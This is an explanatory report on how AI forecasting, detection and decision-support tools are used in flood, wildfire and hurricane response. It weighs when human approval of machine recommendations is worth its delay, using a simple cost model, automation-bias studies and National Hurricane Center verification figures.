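# AI in flood, wildfire and hurricane response, and where people must keep the decision

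## How disaster decisions are made, and where AI now takes part

Emergency management means preparing for disasters, responding to them and recovering afterwards. In a flood, wildfire or hurricane, people have to decide quickly and with incomplete information whether the threat is serious enough to act on, who has to leave and when, what to tell them, which roads they should use, and where to send boats and fire engines. Companies now sell software that uses some form of artificial intelligence (AI) for all of these decisions. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a study of this market by the research organisation RAND, defines AI broadly as computer systems that perform tasks for which a person would need intelligence, such as prediction, planning or perception. Most of these products advise a person, but some machines already act without a person's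 approval. Whether more of them should do so depends first on who makes each decision today.

### One hurricane, many deciders

Suppose a hurricane is five days from the US Gulf coast. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center in Miami, part of the US National Weather Service, make the first decision. They compare the output of many computer models, settle on one official forecast of the storm's track and strength, and revise it every six hours. They issue a hurricane watch about 48 hours before they expect the first dangerous winds and a hurricane warning about 36 hours before. Local Weather Service offices then forecast the wind, rain and rising rivers for particular counties.

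Elected officials decide whether to order an evacuation, and state law determines which ones. In South Carolina the governor gives the order. In Florida and Texas, county officials and mayors usually do, on the advice of the county's emergency manager, who plans for disasters and coordinates the agencies that respond to them. US officials distinguish an evacuation warning, which tells people to get ready, from an evacuation order, which tells them to leave now. The decision is hard because officials must allow for the clearance time, the hours needed for everyone who is leaving to get out of the danger area. For a large coastal city this can be more than a day, so the official has to choose while the storm could still turn towards another part of the coast.

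The county emergency management office or the sheriff usually then writes and sends the message, and can push a short text to every phone in an area through a system that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs. The Weather Service sends its own alerts about the storm, so a resident may hear from two authorities within minutes. The state transport department and the highway police are in charge of the roads. The state normally decides whether to reverse a motorway's inbound lanes so that every lane leads inland, because doing so ties up police along the whole route.

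A county that runs short of generators or water asks the state for more, and the state asks its neighbours or FEMA. A local flood-protection authority decides when to shut the gates of a storm-surge barrier, and the US Army Corps of Engineers, or whoever else runs a dam, decides when to release water from the reservoir. The electricity company decides whether to switch off a substation before salt water reaches it.

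Each of these people has only the time that earlier decisions leave, so if the evacuation order comes a day late, traffic managers have one day less. Decisions in wildfires and flash floods follow much the same sequence, but faster and with somewhat different people. In California, for instance, the sheriff typically orders evacuations on the fire commander's recommendation, sometimes with less than an hour to do it. Jensen and colleagues describe emergency managers as connectors within a system that also includes hospitals, schools, utilities and volunteers. This fits the hurricane example, where the emergency manager is involved in nearly every decision but has formal authority over few of them.

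### Incident command

Once crews are at work, US responders organise themselves under the Incident Command System, which California fire agencies developed in the 1970s after a season of huge wildfires in which crews from different departments struggled to follow one plan. A single incident commander sets the objectives at the scene. Under the commander, an operations chief runs the crews, a planning chief tracks the situation and drafts the plan for the next shift, a logistics chief finds equipment and food, and a finance chief keeps the accounts. Each person reports to one supervisor, who should direct only about five people. Where several agencies share legal responsibility, their commanders form a unified command and agree on one set of objectives. Elected officials keep the powers that state law grants them, including the power to order evacuations, while the incident commander decides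 tactics. This division determines who must approve an AI recommendation. If software proposes moving an engine crew to another street, the operations chief must approve the move, not the mayor.

### Who acts, the person or the machine

*Decision support* is software that informs or recommends and leaves the decision to a person. A forecaster uses it when comparing the storm track from an AI weather model with the tracks from other models. *Delegation* means letting a machine make a decision and act on it without prior approval. Some Californian utilities do this without AI on power lines in fire-prone areas. When a branch touches a wire, protective equipment cuts the current within about a tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to approve it first.

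There are two common arrangements between advice and full independence. With a *human in the loop*, the system waits for a person to approve before it acts. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026), a study by the Aspen Institute's technology programme, Aspen Digital, mentions a city whose public safety agencies are building dispatch software that would automate notifications in an emergency once a person has approved them. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The storm-surge barrier that protects Rotterdam works this way. A computer orders the gates shut when it predicts high enough water, and operators supervise.

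People in the field use terms such as "human-in-the-loop" loosely. Greenberg and Anderson list it among their principles for adopting AI, meaning that AI adds to human judgement and officials stay accountable for the result. This principle doesn't specify when the AI must stop and wait for a person, and deciding when is most of the problem in a fast-moving fire.

### Kinds of AI

Public debate about AI is mostly about chatbots. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that Europe's science academies wrote for the European Commission, warns against treating them as representative of all AI. Five kinds of AI matter in a disaster.

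Forecasting models learn patterns from past records of weather, rivers or fires to predict what comes next. Once trained, an AI weather model can produce in minutes a forecast that takes a conventional physics-based model hours on a supercomputer. Image recognition identifies possible smoke in pictures from a ridge camera, or missing roofs in aerial photographs taken after a hurricane. Optimisation searches for the best arrangement within given limits, such as which of thirty crews should go to which of fifty calls when half the roads are under water. Optimisation is an old technology, and much of it doesn't learn from data, but Jensen and colleagues count planning and scheduling methods as AI.

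Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, generate text. They can draft an alert, translate it or condense a long plan to a page. Agents are programs, now usually built around a language model, that carry out a task in several steps by using other software. An agent might look something up in a database, fill in a request form and pass the result to another agent. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025) explores how agents could help build what responders call a common operating picture, a shared and current view of the incident. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory produced the report for the US Department of Homeland Security. Much of it describes groundwork, such as standards that let agents exchange messages, gateways, audit, and ways of coping with missing or degraded data. The main obstacle it identifies is that agencies' systems share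 data badly, which a better model would not fix.

SAPEA judges that AI does best at standardised tasks with plenty of data, such as monitoring, early warning and damage assessment from satellite images, and that it is not yet well suited to new situations or to moral choices and trade-offs. This is a sensible first division, but real decisions involve both kinds of task. Hurricane forecasting has about as much data as any task in the field, yet the storms that kill the most people are often those without a close precedent. SAPEA also points out that a flood system that performs well in one river basin may fail in another with different terrain, sensors and historical records. A good record elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that a system will work for a county considering buying it.

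### How far use had gone by 2026

Between October 2025 and March 2026, Jensen and colleagues at RAND counted 1,179 products from 717 companies that could be used in emergency management. They divided emergency management into 45 tasks and found at least nine products for each. Just over half of the products serve disaster response. More than 40 percent are general-purpose tools with no design features for emergencies. One in five needs another product to function, and most stop working when the internet connection fails, which is likely in a hurricane. The count relies almost entirely on public information, much of it from the companies themselves, and the team did not observe which products agencies use or how well they perform.

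The best figures on access to AI come from a national survey, Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025). Only 23 percent of local agencies had any access to AI, whether in-house or through another agency, while 92 percent had access to public warning systems. Another 22 percent did not know whether they had access to AI. Access was more common in larger agencies, at 52 percent of those serving more than half a million people and 20 percent of those serving fewer than 50,000. Among the 36 states that answered, 58 percent had access. These numbers date from before July 2025 and access has probably grown since, but the main barriers that local agencies named, money (82 percent) and staff expertise (56 percent), take more than a year to overcome.

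The same survey found that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have one full-time employee or fewer, a figure Greenberg and Anderson cite near the start of their own study. ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, reports that 1,689 local agencies responded. Argonne had identified 7,164, so fewer than one in four took part, and offices too stretched to fill in a questionnaire may well be missing. Such small staffs explain why emergency managers want help from software. They also weaken the standard reassurance that a person will check what the software proposes, because in a one-person office that person also has to answer the phones, talk to the mayor and sleep.

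Greenberg and Anderson draw on workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital held between December 2025 and March 2026 with 49 participants from 37 government, nonprofit, intergovernmental and academic organisations. Officials most often named public information and warning as the most important function. Situational awareness, meaning an accurate and current grasp of what is happening, was the function that wore them out, and many still assemble it by hand from systems that cannot exchange data. Participants proposed 40 uses for AI, and the most popular were predictive analytics and the synthesis of information. Only two of the 40 have the word "automate" in their titles, one for internal notifications and one for parts of the alert process. Most of the others are about supporting, drafting, tracking or analysing, so these managers mostly want decision support. An initiative to spread AI invited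 this small group, so colleagues with no interest in the subject are probably under-represented.

Even this group had many fears. Participants doubted the accuracy of current models and their handling of private data, and worried that AI would erode the experience and empathy the profession depends on. Some feared falling so far behind companies and the public that they could no longer understand or challenge actions based on AI. Managers whose organisations had not approved any language model were uneasy about how their staff might be using one, and thought that junior staff in particular would miss its errors and pass on flawed recommendations. Researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Few participants worried about losing jobs to AI, since most offices have very few staff.

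Participants in an Aspen Digital study said they use language models for research, note-taking, translation and incident action planning. Some use an approved tool, while others use personal accounts and enter only public information. One state official had used one to cut the time needed to prepare a request for a federal disaster declaration from several days to hours. The only emergency manager in one jurisdiction has a language model do research at night for the plans he writes during the day. The main users of more specialised tools, such as image recognition and incident detection, were large organisations. The Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), which summarises the Aspen Digital and RAND studies that the foundation funded, describes adoption as happening "unevenly and informally".

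Few of the AI systems described in the research literature have been tested in real emergencies. *AI in Disaster Medicine*, a review by Peralta, Msheik and colleagues published in JMIR AI in August 2026, examined 168 studies of AI for disasters and health emergencies. In 57 of them, researchers validated the system only through their own internal experiments, in 31 they used simulation, and 34 reported no validation. Thirteen studies (7.7 percent) tested a system on outside data or real cases, two (1.2 percent) tested one prospectively in live use, and two tested how it worked with human users. Published research is an imperfect guide to commercial products, most of which already run at several sites or in several countries, according to Jensen and colleagues. But a product can be widely used without anyone having measured whether it improves decisions, and Jensen and colleagues found that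 verifiable assurance about how companies govern their AI is rare. The JMIR AI review also excludes disaster work unrelated to health, and therefore most weather forecasting, where the evidence is much better because every forecast can be compared with the weather that followed.

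## How to judge whether a decision can be handed to a machine

A county considering whether to let software act on its own can ask five questions about each decision. How much time is there to act? How much harm would a false alarm or a miss do? Can the action be undone? Can a person check the answer quickly? Has anyone tested the system on similar events? The answers rarely all favor the same choice, but they help the county see what it would gain and lose by requiring a person's approval.

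### The five questions

One reason to hand a decision to a machine is that a person has no time to make it. Japan's earthquake warning system processes seismic readings automatically and sends alerts within seconds, because strong shaking follows soon after the first signal. Hurricanes are slower, so this reason does not apply to them. In the United States, AI models now help to forecast the storm, and people still decide when and how to warn communities. *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (Liu, Chu and Feng, 2026) describes both arrangements in a review of 198 studies.

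A false alarm is a call to act when there is no danger, and a miss is a failure to act when there is. Software can turn a ridge camera towards possible smoke without human approval, because a false alarm wastes only a few seconds of camera time, while a miss may give a fire another half hour to grow. Both errors can do serious harm when the decision is whether to evacuate a coastal city. A needless evacuation costs families wages and hotel bills and can kill frail people in transit, and a missing order can leave thousands of people in the path of the surge. Weighing these harms is a judgement about other people's lives, so it should be made by someone residents can vote out, such as a mayor.

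An operator can correct a motorway sign within a minute of noticing that software has put up the wrong text, but nobody can put the water back if software opens a dam's gates too early. Many other actions can be reversed only slowly or with some loss. For example, a hospital that has moved its intensive-care patients inland can bring them back, but some may die during either journey.

A person can easily check a machine's decision when the evidence fits on one screen. An operator who looks at the picture behind a smoke alert can often see in seconds that the "smoke" is dust from a tractor, so human review is useful and takes little time. A plan that assigns thirty crews to fifty calls is much harder to check. A dispatcher may spot that one route crosses a flooded underpass, but can't tell whether a much better plan exists without working the whole problem again. Requiring the dispatcher's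 approval therefore adds delay and little protection. The agency instead has to test the software beforehand, limit what it may do, or have a person make the decision from the raw reports.

Suppose forecasters have tested a river model against the gauges on one river for ten years, including during a major flood. They know how far to trust it there. Then a wildfire burns the hills above the river, and rain runs off the scorched ground far faster than before, a condition in which nobody has tested the model on this river.

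Counting the answers to these questions for and against delegation doesn't settle the decision. When a flash flood reaches a dam at night, there are only minutes to act, which favours letting a machine decide, but the release is irreversible, which is a reason to leave it to a person. Short time is a good argument for delegation only when the agency also has evidence that the machine is usually right, because otherwise delegation could just make the agency's mistakes happen faster.

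### What a human check costs

People often overlook the delay that human approval adds. A short calculation shows when this safeguard is worth the delay. Suppose software recommends an action, such as sending the nearest fire engine to a possible wildfire. The agency can let the software act at once or make it wait for a reviewer. The review time, t, is the number of minutes between the software's recommendation and the reviewer's approval or refusal.

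Let p be the probability that the machine's call is right. With probability 1−p it is a false alarm, and acting on it wastes C. A reviewer who catches a share r of the false alarms therefore saves (1−p)·r·C per call on average. But with probability p the call was right, and then the review does harm in two ways. Each minute of delay costs d, and the reviewer wrongly rejects a share m of the true alarms, each of which brings a further loss L, the loss from a miss. Review pays when the saving exceeds the harm:

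(1−p)·r·C > p·(t·d + m·L)

Take p = 0.8, C = 100, r = 0.7, d = 1, m = 0.02 and L = 500. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real agency. The left side is 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 = 14. The right side is 0.8 × (t + 10), or 0.8t + 8. The two are equal at t = 7.5, so a review does more good than harm only if it takes less than seven and a half minutes. Changing one number at a time changes this limit considerably.

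| Change to the example | Longest review time that still pays |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 minutes |
| Delay costs twice as much (d = 2) | 3.75 minutes |
| The machine is right only half the time (p = 0.5) | 60 minutes |
| A false alarm costs ten times as much (C = 1,000) | 165 minutes |
| The reviewer catches only 40 percent of false alarms (r = 0.4) | 0 minutes |
| The reviewer rejects 3.5 percent of true alarms (m = 0.035) | 0 minutes |
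| The machine is right nine times in ten (p = 0.9) | None: even an instant review does harm |

The last three rows are surprising. Review can lose its benefit, even when it causes no delay, if the reviewer is slightly careless or the machine is already very good. In contrast, the row with the expensive false alarm shows that an agency facing a very costly action should be willing to wait hours for review.

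Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and an automatic system by comparing the expected value of each. The comparison takes into account how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how likely a failure is, and the value of right and wrong decisions. Forecasters use a similar method, the cost-loss rule, to decide how probable a flood must be before it is worth acting.

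The inequality covers only the software's calls to act. A reviewer who sees only alarms can't catch a fire that the software never flagged. The inequality also treats each call separately, although a minute spent on one request keeps the others waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in its test of when review is worthwhile. An unchecked mistake can also spread. If a damage map is wrong and nobody reviews it, crews go to the wrong street, and the next shift's plan starts from where those crews are.

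*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for this last problem. Let a be the share of actions that an AI agent takes without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The average cost per action is (1−a)·c + a·h·(1 + β·a). If h is larger than c, reviewing everything minimizes this cost. If h is smaller, the share to leave unreviewed is (c−h)/(2βh), provided that this is no more than 1. In a worked example where h is a third of c, this share is 0.78, so a person should check about one action in five. For an agency making hundreds of small, similar decisions in a night, it may be better for a tired reviewer to check a sample than to approve each one.

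Neither formula covers responsibility. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) describes a pilot of an AI alerting system in which municipal staff asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong. The researchers responded by logging each recommendation with its time, model version and data sources, and staff then rated their trust at 4.4 out of 5. A log helps investigators afterwards but doesn't make the recommendations more accurate, so the higher trust is not obviously a good thing.

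### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

The value of review depends heavily on r and m, and there is little direct evidence about them from disasters. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) is a systematic review of 51 peer-reviewed studies on decision support, coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training. In one study, a drone-based command platform cut decision delays by 25 percent in simulated disasters, and in another, an augmented-reality tool shortened search-and-rescue tasks by 15 percent. But Domfeh and Dancy don't pool the results, and several of the papers offer a conceptual model with no performance figures. They conclude that many systems have been tried only in narrow settings and on particular types of disaster, and that researchers don't yet fully understand how well explanations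 of an AI's output work for people under stress.

The best estimates come from other fields. The largest collection, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found that combining the two helped when the person was the better performer and hurt when the AI was.

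A person working with a machine does not necessarily do better than the machine alone. But the tasks and results vary widely, and an average is little evidence of whether a reviewer would stop the one catastrophic error in a thousand, which is the main reason for having a reviewer in a disaster. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where the person and the AI did different parts of the job. They can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, but the finding suggests that having a person approve the machine's answers may be a poor use of that person.

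Automation bias is the most obvious reason for a low r. It leads people to overlook problems that the system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. An approval screen that lets people accept with one click but makes them fill in a form to reject would presumably have the same effect.

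In some experiments, wrong advice from an AI has greatly reduced people's accuracy. In one described in the 2026 medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The researchers had simulated the AI, and 12 of its last 40 suggestions were wrong, so the figures show how people react to advice they believe comes from a good system, not how often a real product misleads them. In another study, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, a systematically biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect them. A pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found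 automation bias in only about 7 percent of cases, and the AI improved overall performance in that experiment.

Part of this variation comes from who the participants are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did something close to their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that participants from the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than members of the public. An experienced incident commander may therefore be a better check on a machine than the average result of these experiments suggests. But even among radiologists, experience reduced errors without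 preventing them.

Checking a machine's answer is harder under time pressure. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair was the same person. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system that they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time, and answered again. The system improved their accuracy most when they had the least time. But on average they still did worse than the system alone, and they struggled to correct its errors. The task is a reasonable proxy for quickly checking a picture for smoke, although the participants were members of the public and the system erred on only six of the 78 pairs.

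An experiment that Domfeh and Dancy cite measured the effect of extra time more directly. People disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48 percent of the time with 10 seconds to decide and 67 percent of the time with 25. If a reviewer's r rose in the same way, the longest worthwhile review in the example above would increase from 2 minutes to nearly 7. So r depends on the time allowed as well as on the reviewer. An agency that cuts the review time to a few seconds may still cause an interruption but catch very few errors.

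Fear may matter as well as haste. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, a 2016 experiment, volunteers followed a guide robot in a calm setting before researchers staged an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms. All 26 followed the robot, though half had just watched it navigate badly. Volunteers were less willing to trust a faulty robot in simulations with no emergency, CBS News reported. Researchers from the same group wrote in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) that it is hard to stage a convincing emergency because people know they are in an experiment. Some volunteers may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm.

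### The study in which AI beat people by 39 percent

In September 2025 the news site The Watchers ran the headline "Structured AI beats humans in disaster decision-making by 39%". The research behind it, *Structured AI decision-making in disaster management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025), describes a system that works in five steps. The first three classify a tweet with a photo by whether it is informative about a disaster, what kind of humanitarian information it contains, and whether it shows severe damage. The last two assess damage in a satellite image and in a drone image. At each step one model scores the possible answers, and a second model, trained by trial and error, picks one or requests more data.

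The system chose correctly 88 percent of the time and the people 63.34 percent, a gap of about 25 percentage points, or 38.93 percent of the human score. The people were 61 respondents to a web survey: 30 relief volunteers, 19 disaster victims and 12 people whom the researchers class as stakeholders in disaster management. The researchers recruited them through Facebook, LinkedIn and personal contacts, and did not show them the AI's scores. The 12 stakeholders got 65.22 percent right, no better than the victims.

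The people and models in this study labelled pictures and posts; they did not decide whether to evacuate a town or where to send a boat. An answer counted as correct if it matched the dataset's label, and the researchers call some of those labels noisy. They had also merged categories, so that "mild damage" counted as "little or no damage". A model learns that convention from thousands of examples, while a survey participant has to pick it up from a short training exercise. The five items in a scenario were drawn at random, not from one unfolding disaster. All the tweets came from seven disasters in 2017, and the test items came from the same collections as the training items, so we can infer little from the result about the next hurricane.

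The average also hides the errors that would matter most. The scoring model for drone images found only 47 percent of the destroyed buildings, and the one for humanitarian information found 51 percent of the posts about affected people, while the satellite model was almost perfect. The study does support the claim that software can sort disaster images and posts more accurately than people who have lived through a disaster or volunteered in one. A test of delegation would need to compare trained analysts working with and without the AI's help on a disaster that was not in the system's training data. Dcruz and colleagues regard safety mechanisms for irreversible decisions as essential to any practical use of their framework.

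### Whether crises are too novel to automate

One objection to handing decisions to a machine is that each crisis is new. Models learn from past events, and the worst disasters are often the least like them. Goals shift during an event, for example from saving a neighbourhood to saving the road out of it, and no dataset contains the right answer to a choice nobody has faced before. The disaster can also disable the system itself. Liu and colleagues report that damage to power and communications brought down the automated response after the 2018 earthquake in Indonesia. At Fukushima in 2011, radiation and signal interference disrupted communications and delayed the robots. Any delegated decision therefore needs a fallback that takes effect if the system fails or no person answers in time.

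People also fail in new situations, especially when they are short of time. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medical services, summarises research in which stress led people to reject correct solutions, decide late or rely too heavily on rules of thumb. Like the machine, a tired official facing an unprecedented flood has no record of such floods to learn from. An agency that requires evidence of how the machine performs on novel events should also ask how its own staff perform on them, since Sheridan and Parasuraman's comparison requires error rates for both.

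People make mistakes too, but fifty emergency managers will probably make different ones, while fifty counties that buy the same software may all make the same mistake on the same night. Some of the managers will discover their mistakes by calling a neighbour. A person may also notice that something is odd and improvise.

Much of the disagreement goes away if one asks whether the decision is new rather than whether the disaster is. A wildfire can be the worst in a century and still produce smoke that looks ordinary on a ridge camera. An ordinary storm can pose a new problem if the only bridge out of town is closed for repairs. Developers can program a flood model to recognise a river level higher than any in its records and return the decision to a person. That person needs enough time to act and enough knowledge of what has happened so far to do better than the model, and a manager woken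 by the software at three in the morning may have neither.

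## Forecasting the hazard and agreeing in advance when to act

Officials cannot sensibly evacuate a coast or a valley without a forecast of where the wind, water or fire will be. AI has greatly improved hurricane forecasts and has probably improved river forecasts, but it has not improved forecasts of wildfire spread much so far. Even a good forecast gives only a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before anyone acts. Agencies can make that decision long before a storm forms.

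### Hurricanes

A conventional weather model starts from the current temperature, pressure, wind and humidity and solves the equations of atmospheric motion to predict what follows. An AI weather model starts from the same data but uses patterns learned from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of the world's weather over several decades, instead of solving the equations. It predicts the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and forecasters feed each prediction back in as the next starting point to extend the forecast to ten days or more. Each run takes so little computing that they can make dozens with small variations. The resulting set of forecasts, called an ensemble, indicates how uncertain the outcome is.

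After each season the National Hurricane Center measures how far its forecasts, and those of the models its staff consulted, fell from the storm's actual position. The 2025 season was the first in which AI models fed into its real-time forecasts. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compare the official forecasts with an AI model from Google DeepMind and with the older physics-based models, such as the American GFS. These are the average track errors in nautical miles (one is 1.85 kilometres):

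| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Atlantic, GFS | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 46.0 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 78.9 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 128.6 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 221.3 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 362.3 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's model beat the official Atlantic forecast by 16 percent at two days and did slightly worse at five, where there were only 59 forecasts to compare. In the Pacific it was clearly better from three days onwards. For most of the season the forecasters could see DeepMind's track and follow it, so the table does not purely compare people with a machine. They could not have known in August, however, that it would turn out to be the best single model. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation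 Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett still described the official forecast as more skilful than any individual model, but the Center's own figures for 2025 show otherwise for storm tracks.

A storm's strength is harder to forecast than its position. DeepMind's errors in peak wind were within about a knot of the official forecast's in the Atlantic up to four days ahead, but larger at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. Rapid intensification, a gain of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, is the most dangerous case because a storm can become severe when less time remains than the city needs to evacuate. From 2023 to 2025, the Center's forecasters predicted more of these episodes than the models they were using, though they also missed some. In June 2025 they underestimated how fast Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it struck southern Mexico.

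The Center published its review of 2025 at the end of March 2026, so its review of the 2026 season is probably some months away. Preliminary figures favour DeepMind more strongly. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), from the Miami television station Local 10, cites calculations by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. Up to 6 September, the model had beaten the official track forecast by as much as 30 percent at five days, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together. *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), from NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, records one Atlantic hurricane in the whole season, so the Atlantic contributed little to this result.

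That hurricane, Isaias, struck Destin in Florida on 9 October. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports an analysis by the weather company HurriLab. Three days out, DeepMind's models had the landfall right to within a few hours, while the European and American physics ensembles put it too far west and at least a day late. HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, had led the adoption of AI models at the Center, so he is not a neutral judge, but some bias would not explain a whole day's difference. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that the Center's blend of models forecast the storm's strength better than DeepMind did, but both comparisons cover only this one storm.

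Officials also need forecasts that are steady as well as accurate. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors, but at first its forecasts swung back and forth from run to run while the Center moved its track gradually east. Local 10 explains that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness. A mayor who books two hundred buses on one forecast and cancels them on the next has wasted money and probably some of the public's trust. Steadiness alone is a weak reason to keep a person in charge, though, since software can average successive runs. The forecaster's harder task is to tell a real shift in the track from a passing one. Over 2023–25 the official Atlantic forecasts were both steadier and more accurate than the leading American, British and European physics models, so the Center's preference for steadiness did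 little harm then. It may do more when the alternative is a model as good as DeepMind's.

An official weighing a risk wants to know how probable each outcome is, which averages don't show. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, therefore measured how much probability each ensemble had placed around where the storm actually went. FGN, another DeepMind model, did better than the European physics ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025. It still underestimated peak winds, and the spread of its forecasts did not match the size of its errors.

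### Rivers

An AI river model estimates the flow at a given point from recent and forecast rain, snow and temperature, and from features of the land that drains into the river, such as slope and soil. Google trained its model on data from thousands of river gauges worldwide and also uses it on rivers without gauges. In *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, Matias and Brandt (2026) write that the company forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead in around 150 countries, covering more than two billion people, and urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead. Both work for Google, and their figures describe the reach of the forecasts, not how many alerts were followed by a flood or how many floods came without an alert.

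The best evidence on accuracy is a test that Google's researchers published in *Nature* in 2024. They withheld some gauges from training, forecast those rivers as if they had never been measured, and compared the results with GloFAS, the European Commission's global flood forecasting system. For extreme floods, Google's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the same day. That is a big improvement, and withholding gauges was the right way to test it, but Google designed and ran the comparison. An agency can run its own test by comparing several years of past forecasts with readings from its own gauge. This is rarely possible on rivers without gauges, where Google's model would help most.

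Flash floods in cities often leave no gauge record, so Google used its language model Gemini to extract a history of them from millions of public reports. That history is presumably most complete where people report floods most. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, raised a related concern in *Artificial Intelligence in Natural Hazard Modeling* (2023) that some rural areas may supply too little data to train a model.

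### Wildfire spread and smoke cameras

Fire agencies have used physics-based models of wildfire for more than fifty years. A common American one, the Rothermel model, estimates how fast a fire moves along the ground by comparing two quantities of heat:

speed of spread = heat reaching the unburned fuel each minute (per square metre) ÷ heat needed to ignite that fuel (per cubic metre)

Wind and slope increase the heat reaching unburned vegetation, and dampness increases the heat needed to ignite it. More detailed models need the position and size of individual trees and usually require too much computing power to run during a fire, while faster models leave out much of what makes a fire spread.

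In *Wildfire Management*, Howard (2025) gave a congressional subcommittee the GAO's view of AI in this field. Most machine learning for wildfire improves the inputs to older models, such as vegetation maps. In one study, this made a model's estimates 38 percent more accurate. Using machine learning to predict the spread itself was promising but at an early stage. Howard noted that rare events leave few records to learn from, which may make AI less useful for extreme wildfires. False alerts persist, preparing the data is expensive, and agencies hesitate to adopt models without more evidence that they work.

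The GAO's account of spread models comes from interviews for its 2023 assessment, but fire officials were still cautious in September 2026. Léonard Boussioux, who studies how to divide crews among several fires, told Falconer (2026), in *AI's growing role in wildfire response*, that it is hard to predict which fire will blow up. Past fires are also awkward training data, because crews fought most of them and the record shows how each fire spread with the crews there. Boussioux's team tries to address this by predicting each fire's growth under different levels of suppression. Better fire physics wouldn't fill some other gaps. For example, Jason Fallon of the US Wildland Fire Service told Falconer that a model may lack the information that the residents at the end of a road don't own cars.

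Finding a new fire is much easier for AI than predicting its course. California's system searches images from more than 1,100 cameras for smoke, day and night. In 2023 it detected over 1,200 fires that were later confirmed, some of them before anyone had called 911. That count leaves out fires the cameras missed, perhaps because a ridge hid them, and false alerts caused by fog or dust. Staff at fire command centres look at the image before they send engines, and the utility Hawaiian Electric also has people verify its cameras' alerts. In Colorado in June 2024, a utility's system automatically sent responders the exact position of a lightning fire without this check, and they contained the fire at three acres.

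One success without a check doesn't show that the check is useless. But because the check is so quick, it probably makes sense to notify the crew and the reviewer at the same time and let the reviewer cancel.

### Weather beyond the record

The GAO's concern about rare events applies to all AI forecasting, and the first large test seemed to confirm it. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes this test, in which Zhang and colleagues found that three AI models underestimated both how often heat, cold and wind records were broken and by how much. Physics-based models did better, supposedly because their equations hold at 45 degrees as well as at 35.

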